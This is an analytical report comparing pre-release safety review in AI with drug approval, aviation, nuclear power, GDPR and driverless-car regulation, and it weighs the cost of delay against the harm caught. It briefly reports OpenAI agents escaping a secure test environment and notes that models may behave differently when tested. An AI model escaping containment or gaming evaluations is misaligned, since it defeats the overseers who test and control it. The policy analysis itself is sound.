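The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, but automation helps most with dangers that testers already know how to look for. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work.

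Developers have also published safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. It had described the first release as experimental, but that label made little difference to people who used the model in those weeks. Outsiders could not check Google's reasoning before the public could use the model, so oversight suffered even if the testing was sound.

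AI companies now release models in quick succession. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* describes a similar race. When releases are cheap in that race, each firm answers its rival within one or two months and the lead changes eight to twelve times a year. A company that spent six months testing each model would fall several releases behind.

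But companies do sometimes hold back. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests, then released it in August. Altman pointed out that nobody could recall the weights once they were public. In September 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These delays were short, and OpenAI's second pause came only after the company had seen the danger internally. They fit the theoretical models' prediction that firms will slow down when they expect to bear enough of the harm themselves.

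The cuts and late reports fit the theory of a race to the bottom, but rivalry may not have caused them. A company without competitors might also shorten its tests to save money or please investors. Researchers could separate these causes by checking whether companies spend less time testing a model just after a rival releases a better one than they do at quieter times. They would need the dates when testing of each model began and ended, recorded the same way at every company.

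## Drug approval: what faster and slower review did

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of records showing when a company applied to sell each new drug, when officials approved it, and what harms were reported afterwards. Congress made review stricter in 1962 and faster in 1992. These records and rule changes have let researchers study what happened to speed and safety when oversight changed.

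### Two kinds of mistake

A drug regulator can approve a drug that does more harm than good, or it can delay or reject one that would have helped. Both mistakes can kill people. With a given amount of evidence, a regulator that demands more certainty will approve fewer harmful drugs but hold back more good ones. More evidence would reduce both kinds of mistake, but patients have to wait while companies collect it.

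Harmful approvals are much easier to see than harmful delays. The victims can be identified, their doctors can often trace the injury to the drug, and politicians hold hearings. When someone dies of heart disease a year before a better heart drug goes on sale, the death certificate lists heart disease as the cause, and even a statistician cannot tell which of that year's patients the drug would have saved. Wardell and Lasagna (1975), in *Regulation and Drug Development*, noted that researchers had methods, though poor ones, for estimating the total harm that drugs do, but no comparable methods for estimating the total benefit.

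They gave the example of a benzodiazepine sleeping pill, which Britain approved about five years before the United States did. Benzodiazepines are much less dangerous in an overdose than the older barbiturates. They estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental sedative poisoning in those five years. In New Zealand, a benzodiazepine had taken a third of the market, so they reckoned that early approval and strong official support could have prevented a third of the American deaths, or about 1,200. This figure is rough because it depends on the assumption that the people most likely to poison themselves would have switched as readily as everyone else. Hardly anyone noticed these deaths, although a new drug that killed 1,200 people would have caused a scandal.

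### The 1962 amendments

From 1938, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, approval was automatic. Then thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had not approved, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked, gave the FDA power over human trials and ended automatic approval.

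Review became slower and new drugs became rarer. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, report that the average time from application to approval rose from about 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) in the five years to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that.

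The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the 1962 amendments in 1973. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs responded to demand, measured by factors such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then predicted how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. The actual number had fallen from about 42 a year to 16, and he attributed the whole shortfall from his prediction to the law.

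The libertarian magazine Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) summarizes Peltzman's other results. He found that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug and left the share of ineffective drugs unchanged. They also did a net $300–400 million of damage a year, in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. He also estimated that about 13,000 more Americans would have died if the first effective tuberculosis drugs had arrived two years later.

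Peltzman's model omits everything else that changed around 1962, so it attributes the effects of those changes to the law. Grabowski and colleagues list several rival explanations. Chemists may have made the easy discoveries. Better laboratory methods had made safety testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted them even without the law to protect their reputations. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years, the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen.

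### Did innovation fall everywhere?

The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in England, France and Germany. If the decline was international, an American law could hardly explain all of it.

Grabowski and colleagues tested this by using Britain as a comparison. British companies could draw on the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British children. Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per $10 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

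| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1962–66 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research became about six times less productive in the United States and almost three times less productive in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened in America without the amendments, the law roughly halved the productivity of American research. The researchers' regressions give a similar answer. One version is

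ln(N/E) = constant − 0.85D − trend

where N is the number of new drugs, E is research spending, D is 1 after the amendments and 0 before, and the trend comes from Britain. The law therefore multiplied the cost of each new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Across all their versions the figure ranges from 1.8 to 2.3, which they say accounts for more than a third of the total rise in cost. So Schmidt was right that much of the decline had other causes, and Peltzman was right that the law made a large difference.

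The comparison includes only two years of British data from before 1962, so an unusually good or bad year could push the result either way. Britain also tightened its own rules in 1963, and British companies that hoped to sell in America had to meet American standards. Both would make the British decline steeper and so hide some of the American law's effect. In the early 1970s, just as Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, British productivity fell faster than American productivity, which fits the view that such rules reduce innovation.

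### Did the missing drugs work?

The amendments seem to have deprived patients of useful drugs, not just useless ones. Peltzman compared assessments by hospitals, the American Medical Association and experts who advised state welfare agencies, and concluded that both before and after 1962, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. Sales figures also suggest this. According to Grabowski and colleagues, drugs introduced in 1957–61 took 20% of the prescription market and those introduced in 1967–71 took 5.5%, so the market share of new drugs fell about as steeply as their number.

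But sales show what doctors prescribed, and before 1962 many doctors had no good trials to guide them. The FDA later reviewed products that it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 (31%) ineffective. That review included many combinations and older formulas, so the share among truly new chemicals may have been lower. If 31% of the 42 new drugs a year before 1962 did not work, and all of the 16 a year afterwards did, then 13 of the 26 missing drugs each year would have been ineffective. Losing the other 13 would still be serious if even a few of them would have saved lives.

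Ineffective drugs also harm patients who take them instead of something better. Before the amendments, a patient had no easy way to tell which drugs worked. The law helped protect patients from ineffective drugs, but Peltzman's calculation gives this benefit little weight because his experts found so few such drugs to begin with.

### The drug lag

Wardell and Lasagna compared when 180 new drugs went on sale in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. By the end of the period, 82 were available in both countries. Of these, 43 reached Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 reached the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 reached both countries in the same year. Another 77 drugs were on sale only in Britain and 21 only in the United States.

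They concluded that Britain had gained more than it lost. Britain had withdrawn few of its extra drugs for safety reasons, and most deaths from medicines involved old drugs. In one North American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients, only two of the 27 deaths caused by medical treatment involved new or recent drugs. This is weaker evidence for fast approval than it looks, because doctors prescribe old drugs more often, and strict review may have been one reason so few deaths involved new drugs.

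Some of the British advantages also look worse in hindsight. Wardell and Lasagna counted Britain's four-year lead with clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, as a clear medical benefit, provided that the drug prevented vascular disease. A large international trial later found more deaths among healthy men who took it than among those who took a placebo. Practolol, a heart drug available to British doctors but not American ones, damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But other drugs on the list were as valuable as they seemed. The FDA approved propranolol for angina only in 1973, and for high blood pressure even later, although British specialists already relied on drugs of this type for both.

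The American lag in introducing new drugs continued after Britain tightened its rules. *The drug lag* (1989) found that between 1977 and 1987 Britain was first to introduce 114 drugs and the United States 41. Among drugs that reached both countries, Britain led by an average of about five years when it was first, and the United States by less than two and a half. Britain had required proof of effectiveness since 1971, so that requirement alone cannot explain the gap. Some of the delay must have come from how each country reviewed drugs or from where companies chose to launch.

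### Paying for more reviewers

In 1992, Congress tried to speed up approval without dropping the requirement for evidence. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay the FDA for reviewing their applications, and the FDA promises to decide on 90% of them by a deadline. Congress cut the deadline for most drugs from 12 months to 10 in 1997. Urgently needed drugs have a six-month deadline. If the FDA misses its targets, it risks losing the fees, which by 2008 paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs. The drug review centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

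KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008) reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, so at least part of the earlier delay probably came from a shortage of staff rather than from the time careful review requires. Some of the improvement might have come without the law, because patients' groups, especially people with AIDS, were already pressing the FDA to move faster.

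Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost–benefit analysis of the FDA* that faster review made drug companies $7–11 billion better off and consumers $7–20 billion better off. At $100,000 for a year of life, the total of $14–31 billion is equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life. To set an upper limit on the harm, they attributed to the law all the harm from nine drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. This came to at most 55,600 years of life, less than half the low estimate of the benefit.

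The gain in this comparison was estimated by converting money into years of life, not by counting patients who lived longer. The estimate of harm is even less certain, because it relies on reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and most people who suffer a side effect never report it. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug sold from 1999 to 2004, the estimate from these reports was 1,349 deaths. Graham and colleagues (2005) compared Californians who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers, and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000–140,000 serious cases of heart disease across the country. If 44% were fatal, as they assumed, at least 38,700 people died.

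Philipson and colleagues assumed that each death from Vioxx meant 16.2 lost years of life. At that rate, 38,700 deaths would mean about 627,000 lost years, roughly eleven times their upper limit for all nine drugs. An FDA official objected that these were not real deaths but the product of a mathematical model. Any estimate of excess deaths comes from a model, however, and a comparison with similar patients is a much better guide than voluntary reports.

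The FDA might have approved Vioxx even after a slower review, so the Vioxx deaths do not prove that faster review was a mistake. But if speed were responsible for between a fifth and a half of those deaths, the law's estimated benefits would disappear, so whether the policy looks like a success can depend on one widely used drug.

### Approvals just before a deadline

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted safety withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the FDA's strongest, as serious problems. Such problems affected 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of the rest.

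The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the FDA's drug review centre, also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, drugs approved at other times would make an odd comparison group.

Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008) quotes his admission that "we omitted four or five of the black box warnings", but he said the FDA had missed many as well. The new rates were 15% for 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% for 226 others (about 11). With numbers this small, a handful of disputed warnings could change the size of the gap substantially, although chance alone would rarely produce one so large.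 Only 28% of the drugs in the corrected data were approved near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides must have been counting differently.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the FDA was, in each month of review, to approve a drug that was still waiting, and found that deadlines changed when officials made their decisions. Under the six-month deadline for urgent drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had become unlikely again. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the original deadline and moved to month 10 when Congress shortened it.

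The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. If 5% of the other drugs received a new warning, for example, about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would receive one.

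The researchers also compared the deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after a similar time before there were any deadlines, and found the same pattern. This makes haste a likelier explanation than the alternative, which is that doubtful drugs take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline. However, the comparison cannot rule out every difference between drugs reviewed in different decades.

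Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines mainly rush the last stage of review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. A few more weeks might have improved the label without changing the decision, so the extra problems don't mean that the FDA should have rejected these drugs. The researchers also acknowledge that deadlines may do more good than harm overall.

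Once Congress had set a deadline and tied money to it, anyone could tell when the FDA was late, but the results of a hurried decision might take years to appear. The 1992 law combined deadlines with more reviewers, though governments could adopt either measure without the other. More reviewers let the FDA do the same work in less time, while a fixed deadline makes it stop at a certain point whether or not the work is finished. Carpenter's results are a reason to be careful with deadlines, but they are not evidence against hiring reviewers.

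### Selling drugs on weaker evidence

Another way to save time is to ask for less evidence before a drug goes on sale. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company is supposed to confirm afterwards that patients live longer or feel better.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that 20 of them (43%) benefited patients. The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 29. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were still undecided. Some patients therefore got a useful drug years early, while others spent those years taking expensive and often toxic drugs that may not have helped them.

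The approach depends on regulators promptly removing drugs that prove ineffective, which they don't always do. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. By then, Congress had given the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

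Covid-19 vaccines reached the public quickly because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run one after another, and the FDA gave the applications priority. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine three weeks after receiving the application. The evidence was still strong. In a trial with about 44,000 participants, eight vaccinated people caught Covid-19, compared with 162 who had received a placebo. The FDA had also required about two months of follow-up after the second dose for at least half of the participants.

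Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, an average of nearly 40,000 a day. Few drugs save nearly as many lives, so a long review would have been unusually harmful. The disease was also so common that a large trial could give a clear answer within months. Even unlimited funding could not produce results that quickly for a drug meant to prevent dementia over 20 years.

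Even a large trial can miss rare harms. In April 2021, about six weeks after the release of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, the United States paused its use because monitoring had found six cases of a dangerous clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial. By the 3/n rule, a trial of that size with no cases could rule out only a risk above about one in 7,000, so several more months of testing would not have revealed the problem.

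### A worked example

Suppose companies submit 100 new drugs. Ninety of them will each save 500 lives a year. The other ten will each kill 1,000 people a year until the regulator withdraws them after two years. One extra year of review would catch eight of those ten.

The delay costs 90 × 500 = 45,000 lives, and catching eight harmful drugs saves 8 × 1,000 × 2 = 16,000. The extra year therefore does much more harm than good. It would break even only if each harmful drug killed about 2,800 people a year. More generally, extra review is worthwhile when

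k × h × t > g × b × d

where k is the number of harmful drugs it catches, h is the number of people each would kill per year and t is the number of years until withdrawal. On the other side, g is the number of good drugs, b is the number of lives each saves per year and d is the delay in years.

The answer changes with fairly modest changes to the assumptions:

| Version of the example | Lives lost through delay | Lives saved by catching harmful drugs |
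|---|---|---|
| One year of extra review | 45,000 | 16,000 |
| More reviewers do the same work in six months | 22,500 | 16,000 |
| A three-month review catches six harmful drugs | 11,250 | 12,000 |
| One year of review, but harmful drugs would stay on sale for six years | 45,000 | 48,000 |
| One year of review, but one of the eight would kill 38,700 people in total, like Vioxx | 45,000 | 52,700 |

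A regulator can shorten a year-long review instead of dropping it entirely. If the first three months catch six harmful drugs, they save slightly more lives than they lose, while the remaining nine months lead to 33,750 deaths and prevent 4,000. Hiring more staff reduces the deaths from delay without letting more harmful drugs through, much as the 1992 law was meant to do.

The example leaves out one harmful and one beneficial effect of review. Expensive review discourages companies from developing some good drugs, which was Peltzman's main concern. This does more harm than delaying those drugs by a year, because patients never get any of the benefits. But review also gives companies a reason to drop doubtful drugs early. The ten harmful drugs in the example are only those that companies chose to submit, and there might be 20 or 30 if review became much weaker.

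### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI may be that adding reviewers can shorten a review without lowering its standard. A fixed deadline is riskier because it can make reviewers rush the end of their work. Monitoring after release will catch some harms that no affordable test could find. These lessons apply as much to reviewing AI models as to reviewing drugs.

The difference in visibility applies less well to AI. A drug regulator takes the blame for harmful approvals and hears little about the patients who died waiting, so it has a reason to be slow. AI companies usually decide for themselves when to release a model, and they notice lost sales sooner than harm to other people. The drug lag suggests that an AI regulator with the power to approve models might be too slow, but it does not show that AI companies are too cautious now.

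Drug trials also measure outcomes that everyone can recognise, such as heart attacks, and a pill works the same way whether or not it is being tested. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of how likely people are to lose control of a system, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. An extra year of review might therefore catch far fewer than eight in ten dangerous models. This weakens the case for simply waiting, but the same problems also make a quick review harder to trust.

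Withdrawing a drug stops most of the harm, because pharmacies stop selling it and patients stop taking it. But people can keep using an AI model they have already downloaded after its developer withdraws it, so t in the formula has no clear upper limit.

A drug mostly harms people who took it hoping to benefit, and a doctor could weigh the risk for each of them. The victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack or engineered disease may never have used the AI system, so customers' willingness to accept a risk does not settle whether a company should impose it on others. A drug can also harm only as many people as take it, and one bad drug does not make the other 99 more dangerous. Nothing comparable limits the harm from the most capable AI systems. If one release in a hundred had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 100 million people, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives, more than twice the loss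 from the year's delay in the example. Years of safe releases could easily fail to reveal such a risk.

The drug evidence therefore applies to some AI products more than others. A chatbot that helps patients understand their test results is a lot like a medicine, since its mistakes are common enough to count, they mostly affect its users, and the company can switch it off. The drug lag is a good reason to keep approval quick for products like this and rely heavily on monitoring afterwards, but not to hurry the review of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

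## Aviation, nuclear power, data protection and driverless cars

Other regulated industries differ from medicine in their rules and dangers. For each, we ask what the rule required, what happened to speed and safety, and how well researchers can separate the rule's effects from those of other changes.

### Aviation

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to prove to a regulator that the design is safe. In the United States, certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually takes five to nine years. The standard is that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, testing this directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the chance that several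 fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. AI developers can't yet do this calculation, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates.

A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It cannot make rules or punish anyone. Since 1975 it has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, so it is free to criticise the FAA. When investigators find a fault in one aircraft, the FAA can order airlines to fix every aircraft of that type. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence, which helps investigators learn from errors that did not end in a crash.

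Airlines worldwide grew under this system from about 310 million passengers in 1970 to 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from regulation. Engines became more reliable, simulators improved training, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times the risk in the safest, although airlines everywhere fly many of the same aircraft. Weak oversight may be part of the reason, but the most dangerous countries also tend to have less money for training, maintenance and airports.

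In 1978 the US Congress stopped controlling airline fares and routes but left the safety rules in place. The accident rate kept falling, although critics had feared that airlines would cut spending on maintenance. So fierce competition need not lead firms to cut back on safety if they all have to obey the same enforced rules.

However, passenger numbers measure adoption and are weak evidence of how fast the technology advances. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, and slow certification gives manufacturers a reason to modify old designs instead of starting new ones.

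The Boeing 737 MAX was a modified design of this kind. Airbus had launched a more efficient rival in December 2010, and the next year Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it. Faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

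The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without key FAA officials knowing. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

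Delegation alone does not explain the failure, since the FAA had relied on it for decades while flying became safer. Without delegation, the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, its acting head told senators in 2019. But a regulator that delegates still needs enough experts to notice when a manufacturer leaves something out, and it must be willing to act on what they find. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

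Weak oversight also eventually slowed Boeing down. American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing estimated its direct costs at about $20 billion. After a panel blew out of another MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulation in the United States had a much worse effect on speed. A utility needed one licence to build a plant and another to run it, and regulators could demand changes in between. They added requirements throughout the 1970s, while dozens of plants were under construction, and many more after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

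Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied the cost of 107 American plants. They used a standard formula in which the cost C depends on x, the total capacity built so far:

C = a × x^(−b)

In most industries, costs fall with each doubling of capacity because builders learn from experience. For American nuclear plants, each doubling multiplied the cost by about 2.15, so three doublings made a plant about ten times as expensive. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design, and for three of the four main designs the first plant was the cheapest.

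New safety rules explain part of the rise. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision, while the reactor model stayed the same. A government cost database lists the growing number of safety rules as a cause of these costs, but also rework, constantly changing designs and low worker morale. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

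To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the rise to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work, another 30% to research and development, including a new design, and the remaining 40% or so to other losses of productivity. If the building's cost rose from 100 to 220, for example, it would still have reached 184 without the interruptions.

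The 30% figure is easy to misuse because it covers only one building, which made up 3–4% of a plant's cost, and leaves out the indirect effects of regulation. The new design needed a much thicker steel shell so that natural air flow could cool the reactor in an emergency. The researchers count this change as research and development, although safety was one of its aims, so the full share due to safety is probably higher than 30%. Nobody has measured that share for a whole plant.

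Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, whereas the main earlier studies had covered only 26% of the reactors built. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank that published much of their work, reports in *Not Dead Yet* that costs stayed fairly stable in France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India, and that China and South Korea build long series of the same design. All these countries regulate nuclear safety, so having a regulator cannot by itself explain why costs rose in America.

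In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accuse Lovering and her co-authors of choosing data selectively and including misleading early demonstration reactors. They also object to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion overnight and the builder borrows evenly during construction at 8% a year. With interest, it costs about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $7.7 billion if it takes ten, but its overnight cost is the same. Overnight costs therefore leave out much of the expense that slow regulation can add.

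The timing is also disputed. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* emphasises the delays after Three Mile Island, which affected about a third of the American fleet during construction. But Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, examined seven countries and found that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s, so the accident can't have started the trend.

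The effect of the extra rules on safety is even harder to determine. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the risk is below about one in 1,300 per reactor each year. The plants that utilities never built also matter, because many of them would have replaced coal. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by 2009. A rule that prevented a few nuclear accidents could still have caused more deaths than it prevented if it kept enough coal plants running.

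More predictable licensing has not solved the problem either. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, had a single licence to build and operate from the start. Their builders expected to spend $14 billion but had spent more than $30 billion by the time they finished in 2024. The industry had built almost nothing for a generation and had lost much of its skill.

### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, protects people's control over their data, so in this example privacy is the counterpart of safety. App developers have to obtain consent before using personal data and let users see, correct and delete it. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their yearly revenue, whichever is larger.

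*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. The number available fell by about a third in 2018. Withdrawals peaked at 600,000 in the quarter when the GDPR took effect, compared with about 100,000 in a normal quarter, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

The withdrawn apps were mostly unpopular, and together had an average market share of 3.3%. The new apps that never appeared may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers couldn't predict which apps would succeed. If they could, the law would have stopped mainly the failures. The researchers' model implies that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. The model doesn't put a value on privacy,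 which improved only slightly. The share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50% to 44%, and part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

The study has no proper comparison group, because the law affected developers everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38–50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Kollnig and Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) suggest that the apps disappeared because Google had begun its first big purge of outdated apps. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in March, weeks before the law applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no similar collapse.

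This objection is strong for the figures on withdrawals but weaker for those on new apps, since the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, which Google's purge could not have caused. The researchers' survey of 650 German developers also suggests that the law had an effect. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably reduced the number of new apps, though perhaps by less than 47%, because the number had started falling before the law took effect and other changes in the market may have contributed.

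### Rules that start at a threshold

A sharp cut-off in a law can give researchers a better comparison. French companies with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council, create a health and safety committee and meet other labour requirements. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies just below the threshold also increased their innovation less than others when foreign demand for their products grew, apparently because growth would have taken them over it.

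Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After 30 years, the country would be about 3% poorer than without the rules. The losses were confined to small improvements. Radical innovation did not fall, since a company that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to attempt something big enough to justify it.

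The comparison around the threshold is more convincing than a before-and-after study, but the economy-wide figure depends on the model used to estimate it. The study also concerns labour law and does not measure what workers gained. Its clearest lesson for AI is that if a law applies in full once a company's revenue or training compute passes some level, companies may stay just below it, so it may be better to phase the duties in gradually.

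### Tests of the Porter hypothesis

Tests have given fairly good support to the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that strict environmental rules encourage innovation. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that when American industries' compliance costs rose by 1%, their research spending later rose by about 0.15%, although they did not obtain more patents.

Lanoie and colleagues (2011) tested each step of the argument with data from about 4,200 facilities in seven rich countries. Stricter policy was associated with more environmental research, and that research improved business performance, but not enough to offset the direct burden of the rules. This supports the weak form of the argument but contradicts the strong one, in which innovation more than pays for compliance. However, the measures were crude. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, points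 out that the study used how important policies seemed rather than how strict they were, and recorded whether a facility had a research budget but not its size.

Studies disagree about how environmental rules affect productivity. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) estimated that American air-quality rules reduced the productivity of polluting plants by 4.8%, after allowing for plants that closed. Berman and Bui (2001) found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive under very strict rules while refineries elsewhere became less so. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, report that environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. The OECD considers the evidence as a whole inconclusive. The strong form may be true of some rules, but the evidence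 falls well short of showing that any given new rule will pay for itself.

A narrow form of the hypothesis holds that companies innovate more when a rule sets a goal and leaves them to choose the method. Lanoie and colleagues found some support for it. The experiments on safety training give a reason to expect the same in AI, since methods that made a model about equally safe differed enormously in how much of its ability they destroyed. A law prescribing an early method could have forced developers to keep using it after someone found a better one.

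### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are themselves AI systems, so this case applies more directly to AI development. In California, companies need separate permits to test cars with a safety driver, test them without one and carry the public. They also have to report how far their test cars drive and how often a safety driver takes over. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) puts the total at more than 9 million test miles in a year. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, checks companies' plans for passenger safety. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated plan that Waymo, Google's sister company, needed before it could expand to new areas with a new vehicle.

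These steps may have slowed Waymo. Arizona required little paperwork, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. California did not let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive on, so the rules may not account for all the delay.

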